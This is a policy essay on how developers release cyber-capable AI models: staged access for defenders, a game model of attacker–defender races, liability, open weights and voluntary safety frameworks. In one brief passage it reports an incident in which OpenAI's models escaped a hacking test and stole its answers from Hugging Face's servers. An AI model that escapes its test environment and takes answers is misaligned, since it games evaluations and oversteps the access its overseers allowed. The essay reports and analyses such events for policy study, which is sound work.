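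Attackers may also adopt new tools sooner than defenders. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, argue that attackers have direct financial or strategic reasons to use AI and little to stop them, whereas many defenders lack the money, the expertise or enough trust in the tools. A Google white paper adds that the average time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is first used in an attack is falling fast, and that fixing flaws manually is not enough to keep up.

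The software industry already gives defenders a head start through its custom of warning a maker about a flaw before publishing it, usually 90 days ahead with a possible 30 more. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning to a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu, in which the best deadline was long enough for the maker to produce a fix but short enough to make it hurry. The custom works if attackers do not already know of the flaw, are unlikely to find it before the fix is ready, and need some time to work out the flaw by studying the fix.

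Landolt and colleagues say that AI models weaken all of these conditions. Anyone with a capable model can find the same flaw with little effort, and attackers can now turn a published fix into an exploit in hours rather than days or weeks. Keeping a flaw secret gives little protection if attackers can find it themselves. Landolt and colleagues therefore focus on the timing of an earlier step, each side's access to the model that finds the flaws.

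How long a head start helps defenders depends on when the flaws were introduced. Anthropic hoped in April for a "durable advantage" for defenders and in June for a permanent one, even though it expected rivals to catch up within a year. A lasting advantage is plausible for old flaws, like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, because nobody can exploit a flaw on machines that already have the fix. But programmers keep introducing new flaws, and an earlier head start does nothing about those. Anthropic's partial answer is that many Glasswing partners now check their software with the model before releasing it, which they can keep doing after attackers have the same tools.

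### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had already given the approach a name in May 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* calls it differential access, meaning that developers shape access to advanced cyber capabilities so as to give defenders an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

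- **Promote access.** The developer makes a lower-risk capability openly available and encourages important defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access.** The developer controls who gets a medium-risk capability and actively brings in the defenders it considers a priority.
- **Deny by default.** The developer gives the most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking skills on the level of a nation-state, only to a few selected defenders.

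Some defenders get the capability whether access is denied by default, managed or promoted. These three labels fit the schemes of 2026 fairly well. Glasswing began as deny by default, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a form of managed access. Google promoted access by letting any Cloud customer use CodeMender with its public models.

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* explains how a developer should choose an approach to access. The developer first assesses what the model could do for defenders and attackers, including any capabilities other people could add by retraining it or connecting it to tools. It then sets a goal, such as giving researchers who look for flaws an early start. Next, it rates possible users by how securely they could use the model and how much depends on them. Finally, it chooses an approach and builds the controls.

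The two ratings often conflict. Glasswing's launch partners were among the most capable defenders, but Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities also run vital systems and have spent too little on security for years. A developer could start with the companies that have the widest reach, such as cloud and security providers, because their improved tools would protect many customers at once. Or it could start with energy, water, transport and communications, where a successful attack would do the most damage. Ee and Kraprayoon see a case for both. The 2025 report proposed a "rapid response force of keystone defenders" made up of companies like Apple and CrowdStrike, which both later joined Glasswing.

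Ee and Kraprayoon, who developed the idea, do not think early access is enough. They compare a restricted release to a Covid-19 lockdown. China's restrictions suppressed the virus for two years, but many vulnerable older people remained unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. They want governments to use the time gained from restricted release to turn models into tools that a water company could run, and to send engineers to help install them. As a small example, they cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools for finding and fixing flaws in hospital systems.

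Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that the developers' schemes concentrate on finding flaws, which can help attackers if the organisations running the software cannot fix them in time. By June Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and fixing them. Price is another obstacle, since Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also want US agencies to use such models on software the government wrote for itself, which Glasswing does not cover.

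A head start also requires keeping attackers out while it lasts. A company with early access becomes a more valuable target, because someone who breaks into its account can use the model too. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists precautions beyond the rules on staff and logins: Google runs background checks on applicants, requires partners to track which employees use the model, and forbids them to share or resell access.

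Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricting a model delays its benefits for everyone else, makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims about it, and divides organisations into those with the newest AI and those without it. They think society as a whole should decide which capabilities justify restricting access.

### Adapting before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a broader argument about what to do before a capability spreads. She agreed that advanced AI could help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, that some people would try, and that society was not ready to stop them. But she rejected the conclusion that governments must keep such models out of the wrong hands indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down model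 weights and requiring safeguards.

The objection is that although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, matching any given level of ability gets much cheaper. Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets, such as following the most advanced systems, from fixed-capability targets, such as stopping novices from hacking the power grid. A government can pursue the first kind by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but for the second it must watch a growing number of people. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

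Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors would only need to watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Controls on AI models would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner proposes instead to treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyber attacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective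 equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in either field and presents these ideas as sketches.

Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by keeping frontier models private for a while before anyone publishes an open equivalent. Toner favours this kind of limited restriction. Researchers can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting the capability earlier. Toner judged that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun in 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats.

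This supports delay more than it supports early access. A government that knows what a dangerous model can do can stockpile masks or plan for blackouts without ever using the model. Access matters more in cybersecurity, where the model itself finds the flaws that need fixing. Toner includes that use of frontier models as one part of a larger effort. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the related argument that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

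Toner acknowledges that adaptation might not work. The buffer could be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, especially if several new dangers arrived within a few years. Somebody could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. Toner also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI systems, since societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

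### A model of the race

Landolt and colleagues model the case for a head start as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and chooses a window of W rounds. The defender gets the new model at once, while the attacker has to keep using the previous one until the window ends. If W is zero, both get the new model together, as in an ordinary public release. The lab can also choose an embargo, under which neither side gets the model.

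The defender and the attacker then race over the same software flaws. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses. The defender has to detect the flaw, then build, test and ship a fix. The attacker has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Attacks do less damage as more users install the fix. Once the defender has shipped a fix, the attacker can also take a shortcut by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

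The lab calculates how the race would go for each possible window and picks the one with the highest payoff:

payoff(W) = defender welfare(W) − c × W

Defender welfare is minus the sum of the expected damage from attacks and the cost of the defender's work. A longer window prevents more damage, but the lab loses a constant amount, c, in each round that it keeps the model from the public. The best window ends when another round would save the defender less than c.

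A small example shows why having a better model than the other side matters so much. Suppose that detecting a flaw, building a fix, testing it and building an exploit each succeed with probability 0.5 per round on the new model and 0.2 on the old one. A step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p rounds on average, so each of these steps takes 2 rounds on the new model and 5 on the old. Shipping the fix always takes one round. With the new model, a defender needs 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 rounds on average to detect the flaw and build, test and ship a fix, and an attacker needs 2 + 2 = 4 to detect the flaw and build an exploit.

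| Who has the new model | Average rounds until the fix ships | Average rounds until the exploit is ready | Chance that the exploit is ready before the fix ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 4 | 81% |
| Neither | 16 | 10 | 73% |
| Only the defender | 7 | 10 | 33% |

When both sides have the same model, the attacker usually wins, however good the model is, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. Upgrading both sides speeds up both, but it slightly improves the attacker's chances because the defender still needs a full round to ship a fix. If only the defender gets the new model, the defender usually wins, though an attacker with the old model can still get lucky.

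Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, not on the level they share. In the example, however, upgrading both sides cuts the attacker's average lead from 6 rounds to 3, so attackers have less time to use each flaw before a fix ships. A shared improvement can therefore help the defender somewhat. Two features of the paper's model counteract this benefit. Users install fixes at the same pace whatever AI model the defender has, and damage counts only up to a fixed final round, so an attacker who is ready sooner has more rounds to attack.

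### Calibration and results

To apply the model to real releases, Landolt and colleagues treated each round as one week and ran the game for 48 rounds. They based the speed at which users install fixes on an industry estimate that software companies take about 63 days on average to deal with a flaw. In the model, a fix therefore reaches everyone nine rounds after it ships.

Nobody has measured how often a model completes each step in a week, so Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to estimate the success rates for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. They gave it benchmark results and system cards and had it answer as each of five experts: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. The average estimates for Mythos Preview were 0.31 for detecting a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for building a fix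 and 0.37 for testing it.

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the example's sum at those rates comes to about 10 weeks for the defender to ship a fix and about 7 for the attacker to build an exploit. With only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker would need about 12 weeks and would usually finish after the defender.

The full game gave a similar result. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6 and only the defender had Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare improved to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26.

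According to the simulated experts, the success rate for building exploits rose more than sixfold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the rate for building fixes rose about three and a half times. At GPT-4o's rates, the defender would on average ship a fix in about 35 weeks, before the attacker was ready at 39 weeks. The balance therefore shifted towards the attacker as the shared level of capability rose, and this probably explains part of the rise in attacks.

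In a game modeling the release of Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best period of defender-only access was 24 rounds, or about 168 days. This improved defender welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release. Denying the attacker access for the whole game would have improved it by 3.75, so a longer wait could have added little.

Landolt and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the estimated success rates. For each of four releases, they drew 150 sets of rates from the range of the simulated experts' answers and solved the game again for each set, assuming a single flaw.

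| New model and the one before it | Draws in which a head start was best | Median window in weeks | Average reduction in attacks against public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini after GPT-4o | 87% | 25 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 after o4-mini | 85% | 19 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 after Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview after Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 | 23% |

The case for a head start was strongest for Mythos Preview, whose biggest improvements were in attack. But o4-mini, a far weaker model, had the longest window, because both sides worked slowly at that level and the defender needed more time. The game assigns the same damage to an exploit of a given flaw no matter which model built it, so it can help a developer decide how to release a model already judged dangerous, but it can't be used to determine which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

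A separate analysis found that the ability to build and test fixes had the largest influence on the number of successful attacks and on the defender's welfare, ahead of the ability to find flaws. This is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in June about the bottleneck, and suggests that defenders gain most from a head start if the model also helps them finish fixes.

How quickly users installed fixes also mattered, because an attacker can learn from a fix that users have not yet installed. Exploits learned from fixes made up as much as 21% of the attacker's total when there was one flaw and as much as 54% when there were two, but they disappeared when fixes reached everyone within about two weeks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines this side effect in practice, studying whether the flaws disclosed through Glasswing also helped attackers.

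### What the model leaves out

The shares of 80% to 95% are less certain than they look, because they reflect disagreement among five characters played by one language model, GPT-5.1, which could be wrong in ways that all five share. The lab's delay cost is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues found the range of costs that made the choice of window a real trade-off, then picked a value inside it. For Mythos Preview, some head start was best at every cost they examined, but its length depended on the cost and on the number of flaws, doubling from 12 weeks with one flaw to 24 with two. They could not solve the game for more than three flaws, whereas Anthropic reported thousands. They accept that the model identifies a good strategy but not a precise duration.

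Some simplifications bias the results in known directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes the defence look stronger than it would be in practice. The attacks look more damaging because the attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores cost.

A more serious gap for the policy debate is the assumption that the attacker can get the new AI model only from the lab, at the time the lab has chosen. In practice, a rival could release an equivalent model in the sixth week of a 24-week window, or someone could steal the original. The analysis also assumes a single defender who always receives early access. In 2026, most organisations were outside Glasswing and benefited only if a partner fixed software that they used. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs, differences among defenders and the use of safeguards to future work. They also warn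 that a lab weighing its own commercial losses may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

### Making defenders use the time

The defender in this game always works on fixes as hard as possible. A real company decides how much to spend on security and may spend too little if other people bear much of the loss from a breach. The economist Joshua Gans models this decision in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank fixes the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach.

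A policymaker in this model can use a defensive window, which gives the bank time to remove flaws before the attacker can start, and liability, which is the share of the harm from a breach that the bank must pay for. Liability determines how hard the bank works during the window. With no liability, the bank has little reason to use the time, even if the window is long. Whether AI developers should pay for harm their models cause is a separate question.

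Gans finds that holding the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than holding it liable for all of it, even when the bank has a head start, because the attacker reacts. An attacker who expects the bank to fix flaws quickly will hurry to find one first. Suppose that moving from half to full liability leads the bank to spend another $2 million on security. If the attacker carried on as before, this might prevent $3 million of expected harm. If the attacker sped up in response, it might prevent only $1 million, which is less than the bank's extra spending.

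The best level of liability therefore depends on the length of the window. While the attacker is shut out, the bank can respond to strong incentives without the attacker searching at the same time. Lengthening the window never lowers the best level of liability, and in the main case Gans studies, a long enough window makes full liability best. But a long window delays everyone else's use of the model. If that delay does enough harm, a shorter window with partial liability can do better. A policymaker who sets the window before considering liability could miss this combination.

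Choosing the length of the window and the level of liability together can lead to withholding, staged access or immediate release. The more valuable it is to make the model widely available, the stronger the case for a short window and weaker liability. Immediate release is best if any delay would lose more value than the harm it prevents. Staged access makes sense when the bank can remove enough flaws during a limited window to justify the delay. Withholding is better if the harm from wider access would outweigh its value even after the bank has had time to prepare.

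Gans derives the policy results for a bank that starts with little exposure. They may not apply to organisations with a large backlog of flaws, such as many of the hospitals and utilities that Ee and Kraprayoon want to help.

Gans agrees with Landolt and colleagues that more capable models strengthen the case for staged access, but they differ on how greater capability affects the length of the window. In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, a bigger jump from the old model to the new one lengthens the best window, because the attacker falls further behind while it lasts. Gans finds that when the bank and the attacker get equally better at searching, staged access becomes worthwhile in more cases, but the window doesn't necessarily need to be longer. One likely reason is that a bank that can search faster needs less time to prepare.

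## The case for releasing widely

Critics of restriction mostly accept that models like Mythos are good at finding software flaws, but they doubt that keeping such a model from most users makes anyone safer. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, made this case in August 2026 in the online journal of CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States. Williamson wants policymakers to assume that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models and will ignore any rules about them. Security would then depend on whether defenders have them too. On this view, a restriction at best delays determined attackers and at worst leaves defenders behind them.

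Both supporters and critics of a head start expect the capability to spread. Supporters conclude that the most important defenders should have it first, while critics conclude that every week of restriction leaves all the other defenders exposed.

### Whether attackers have comparable tools anyway

The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, argued in June that models already on sale came close to Mythos. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

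R Street also relied on an experiment by AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes how the company isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased in April and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos had found and exploited by itself. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model identified the whole chain of errors, but another that had done well on FreeBSD classified the code as safe.

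Fort acknowledged that AISLE had already picked out the faulty function, whereas Mythos had to find it in a whole operating system. At a reader's suggestion, AISLE also ran the repaired FreeBSD code three times through each of six models. Only one model recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a flaw every time. The flaw let an attacker send only about 304 bytes at once and the attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos split it across 15 requests. None of the models repeated this step, the cleverest in Mythos's attack. Several suggested other ways around the limit, but AISLE did not test them.

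Fort answers that a good system can make up for a weaker model. Software around the model can narrow the search and filter out false alarms, and cheap models can scan far more code for the same money. AISLE has some results to support this. It found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, while Mythos Preview found one, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). The count doesn't show how much effort went into each search, and AISLE has a commercial reason to play down the importance of any one model.

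The experiment is evidence that experts with cheap models can find much of what Mythos finds. That is a narrower claim than R Street's conclusion that attackers' access to frontier-level models was "no longer theoretical". A skilled criminal group could build a system like AISLE's, but novices could not, and they would gain most from a model that does the whole job unaided.

Anthropic itself used the critics' argument in June to object to a US government order that forced it to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Reece (2026), a blogger, quoted its statement that the capability behind the order was "widely available from other models" and that defenders used it every day. Anthropic was referring only to what one report had demonstrated, not to everything its models could do.

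R Street adds that equal access favours the defender. A bank can run a model continuously on its own source code, and any flaw it fixes is gone for good. Landolt and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion, because in their game an attacker with the same model usually finishes first. But they gave both sides the same chance of detecting a flaw, which leaves out the bank's advantage of having the source code. At the success rates they estimated for Mythos Preview, a bank that detected a flaw instantly would need about seven weeks to build, test and ship a fix, about as long as an attacker would need to detect the same flaw and write an exploit. Having the source code might therefore make the race roughly even. The bank has no such advantage with open-source software, which attackers can also read, and it often cannot fix software it has bought.

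### The defenders left out

The second objection is about who receives access. R Street argues that small organisations lose out when a company or a regulator chooses the users. Glasswing favoured large, well-known companies, and many of the defenders that OpenAI vetted for GPT-5.5-Cyber were the same companies. Foreign defenders also worry about being cut off. The June order barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and in practice everyone lost access, including defenders in the United States and allied countries. Williamson thinks fear of being cut off is one reason officials in Brussels support open-source AI.

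Williamson's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test and stole the answers from Hugging Face's servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff investigating the attack first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours, when the analysis would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

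Williamson concludes that AI defence can match AI attack as long as safety guardrails do not hinder the defenders. Hugging Face was more cautious. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face could use the commercial models, but their safeguards stopped the work, so the example also has little to do with restricted release. It is stronger evidence against releasing a model to everyone behind safeguards, one of the main alternatives to restricting it. GLM-5.2 did the job, so Hugging Face did not need the most advanced model either, at least for this task.

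Wider trusted access is another alternative, and OpenAI shares part of the criticism. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI argued against confining such systems to a small group of approved partners. The same month, OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to use identity checks and objective criteria, and to automate more of the decisions over time, so that small organisations could qualify as well as large ones.

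This does more for small defenders than for those who object to any gatekeeper. OpenAI still sets the criteria, and it kept the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. Approval is also of little use unless it comes before an attack. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, but only after the break-in. In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

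Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had previously complained that Anthropic's filters blocked harmless requests. The classifiers diverted few Fable 5 sessions overall, but that average is a poor guide to the rate for security staff, whose ordinary requests look like attacks. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued. Until then, the people most affected by the safeguards include many defenders whom Glasswing left out.

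### Commercial advantage and the marketing charge

R Street expects selective access to distort the market. Large firms can afford the lawyers and lobbyists needed to stay in favour, and the first firms to get a tool often set the standards that later ones must follow. Developers also have a reason to move money from research and security into compliance and public relations.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published in July and signed by well over 100 companies and organisations, makes a similar argument about the developers. It argues that closed models leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers, while open-weight models create competition and bring down costs. Many of the signatories would profit from that competition. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the effort, sells the chips that run the models. But eight of the eleven outside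 organisations that launched Glasswing also signed, counting Amazon for its cloud division, so companies can evidently accept early access to one closed model without wanting the whole market to be closed.

Other critics suspect that calling Mythos dangerous was a way to promote it. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of AI companies, judged the model only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He felt that "we were played" and recalled similar rumours in 2024 about an OpenAI model. In June, he added in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning and that two months later the model was suddenly safe enough to sell.

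Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, according to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a transcript of a Bloomberg interview. He also said that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of the year, before the announcement, which is another good explanation for the rise in valuation. Anthropic had said in April that it would wait for safeguards, and Fable 5 had them.

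The timing still gives Marcus's suspicion some support. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release, and a week later it released Fable 5. Anthropic may simply have accepted safeguards that blocked too much, but outsiders cannot tell how much commercial pressure influenced the decision.

Ben Thompson raised the same difficulty in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He asked why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it would fight a government that was doing what Anthropic said it wanted. Thompson found Anthropic's actions understandable but thought the way it justified them fed the cynicism. He also thought that calling Mythos too weak to justify drastic government action missed the point, since some later model would be strong enough. Reece doubted that the June shutdown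 was marketing, because Anthropic seemed annoyed by it, but observed that telling everyone a model is dangerous influences how they see it, whether or not the claim is true.

A safety restriction could also hide a shortage of computing capacity. In the Bloomberg interview, Emily Chang asked Amodei about reports of strained servers and customers running out of tokens. Amodei replied that Anthropic had not bought too little capacity by any reasonable standard, but had planned to grow tenfold a year and then grew much faster. A shortage might help explain why so few customers got an expensive model in April, but not why Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5 in June while selling Fable 5 to everyone.

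### Checking the claim of danger

Restricting a model also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the restriction was necessary. Anthropic did not fully share the test results behind its warning about Mythos, according to AI Directory's summary of comments by the security expert Bruce Schneier to the Financial Times. Schneier thought the warning could have come months earlier or later, but that the broader risk from AI-assisted hacking was real.

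The open letter's signatories add that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many researchers can examine an open model and develop protections for it. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends open systems to organisations with sensitive data, because their security teams can then inspect how the monitoring works instead of relying on a vendor's claims. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it benefits if organisations follow this advice.

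Mythos did receive some outside scrutiny. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute found it could take over entire simulated company networks, provided they were "small, weakly defended and vulnerable". This is a serious ability, but a buyer or regulator would want to know about that limit. The finding suggests that a developer can answer much of this objection by giving independent testers access and letting them publish. These testers still need the developer's permission, unlike researchers with a downloaded model.

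### Open-weight models

The open letter came out of a dispute about Chinese models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability.

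Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had signed the letter, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had not. In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied ever having wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory tests of both open and closed models to settle such questions before release.

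*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that how open a model is should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. The central reason is that nobody can recall released weights, even after users have removed the protections by retraining the model. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the protections by accident. Licences do not help much. Chinese researchers, for example, reportedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

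Under their proposal, most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as medical databases release genetic data to approved users. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would withhold the model.

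This would preserve more outside research than a simple choice between open and closed. Vetted downloads are its weak point, because one leak could make the model public permanently. The scheme also needs common standards. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek openly released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, but even if they had, nothing would have stopped DeepSeek from releasing the model.

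### Which arguments apply to biology

CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article that discusses Mythos together with OpenAI's restricted biology model, GPT-Rosalind. The arguments for wide release are harder to apply to GPT-Rosalind, because R Street and Williamson write about software, and the open letter's argument that defenders need comparable models is about cybersecurity.

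The case for equal access depends on defenders being able to use the model to remove the weakness that an attacker would exploit. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to its users, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. Amodei worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as an example. Even if attackers will eventually get the capability, the longer time needed to build defences is a reason to value delay more in biology than in software.

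Someone planning a biological attack also needs more than a model, whereas someone with a copied software exploit needs only a computer. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, that differ on how urgent the biological danger is. Both reports conclude that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself and that an attacker would still need substantial expertise. Governments can also control laboratory equipment and precursor materials, so restricting access to the model is only one way they can stop an attack.

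The complaint about unequal access also applies to biology, although the harm is different. A vaccine researcher who is denied access loses time on useful work, but the denial does not usually leave a known weakness open to attack. Small and foreign laboratories are at the same disadvantage as small and foreign security teams. The commercial objection applies fully, since a developer can profit from exclusivity or a reputation for building powerful models whatever the hazard.

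Outsiders have even more reason to want scrutiny in biology, but it is harder to get. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic believes Mythos 5 cannot replace human expertise in developing chemical or biological weapons, but finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use it for that purpose. A developer can publish a hash of the details of a software flaw first, then the details themselves once a fix is out. A recipe for a dangerous virus may never become safe to publish, so the public would have to rely on a few trusted testers to confirm the danger.

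## The case for voluntary commitments

A developer that gives defenders early access, or sells a model with safeguards to everyone, can reverse that decision a month later. Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that public promises can make such decisions dependable without a law. They may disagree about who should get a dangerous model, but they think the developer should decide, provided it publishes its rules in advance and outsiders can see whether it follows them.

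### How a promise can influence a developer

Unlike a general promise to act responsibly, a safety framework ties each capability threshold to particular protections, so staff should know what to do when a test shows that a new model can break into servers. Writing these rules before the company has the model also makes it harder for the company to pick a convenient definition of danger after seeing the results.

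No authority enforces the framework itself, so the company needs other reasons to follow it. Breaking a public promise can damage its reputation and send customers to a competitor. Employees may protest or leave, and legislators may pass a law if promises fail. President Trump made the commercial argument in September 2026, saying that the companies would police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

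The risk of lawsuits under existing law also gives companies a reason to test carefully, whether or not they have promised to. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California law on computer access. Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

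All of this depends on someone noticing a problem and being able to act on it. Customers rarely know which tests a developer skipped, and they may reward whichever company releases the more capable model first. Employees know more but cannot overrule their managers. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

### What a safety framework asks for

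METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies companies had published by December 2025 and identifies nine elements.

| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 | What it asks of a developer that finds a hazardous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Compare the test results with a level of danger defined beforehand |
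| Model weight security | 11 | Protect the trained parameters from thieves, including more skilled ones as the danger grows |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Limit access or add safeguards so that users cannot misuse the capability |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Stop the release if those protections are not ready |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Stop building the model if the protections are not ready |
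| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Test hard enough to avoid underestimating the model |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Test at set points, such as during training and before and after release |
| Accountability | 12 | Have people inside or outside the company check that it follows the policy |
| Updating the policy | 12 | Revise the rules as understanding of the risk improves |

Six policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42. The least common element, full elicitation of a model's capabilities during testing, is one of the most important, because a threshold doesn't help if weak tests make a dangerous model look safe.

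The counts show that a policy contains an element but not how firmly the company has committed to it. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, while xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

The firmer policies still leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI's policy requires protections when a model crosses either of two thresholds, but OpenAI decides when they are sufficient. It will not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the model's Critical rating because it considered its safeguards good enough.

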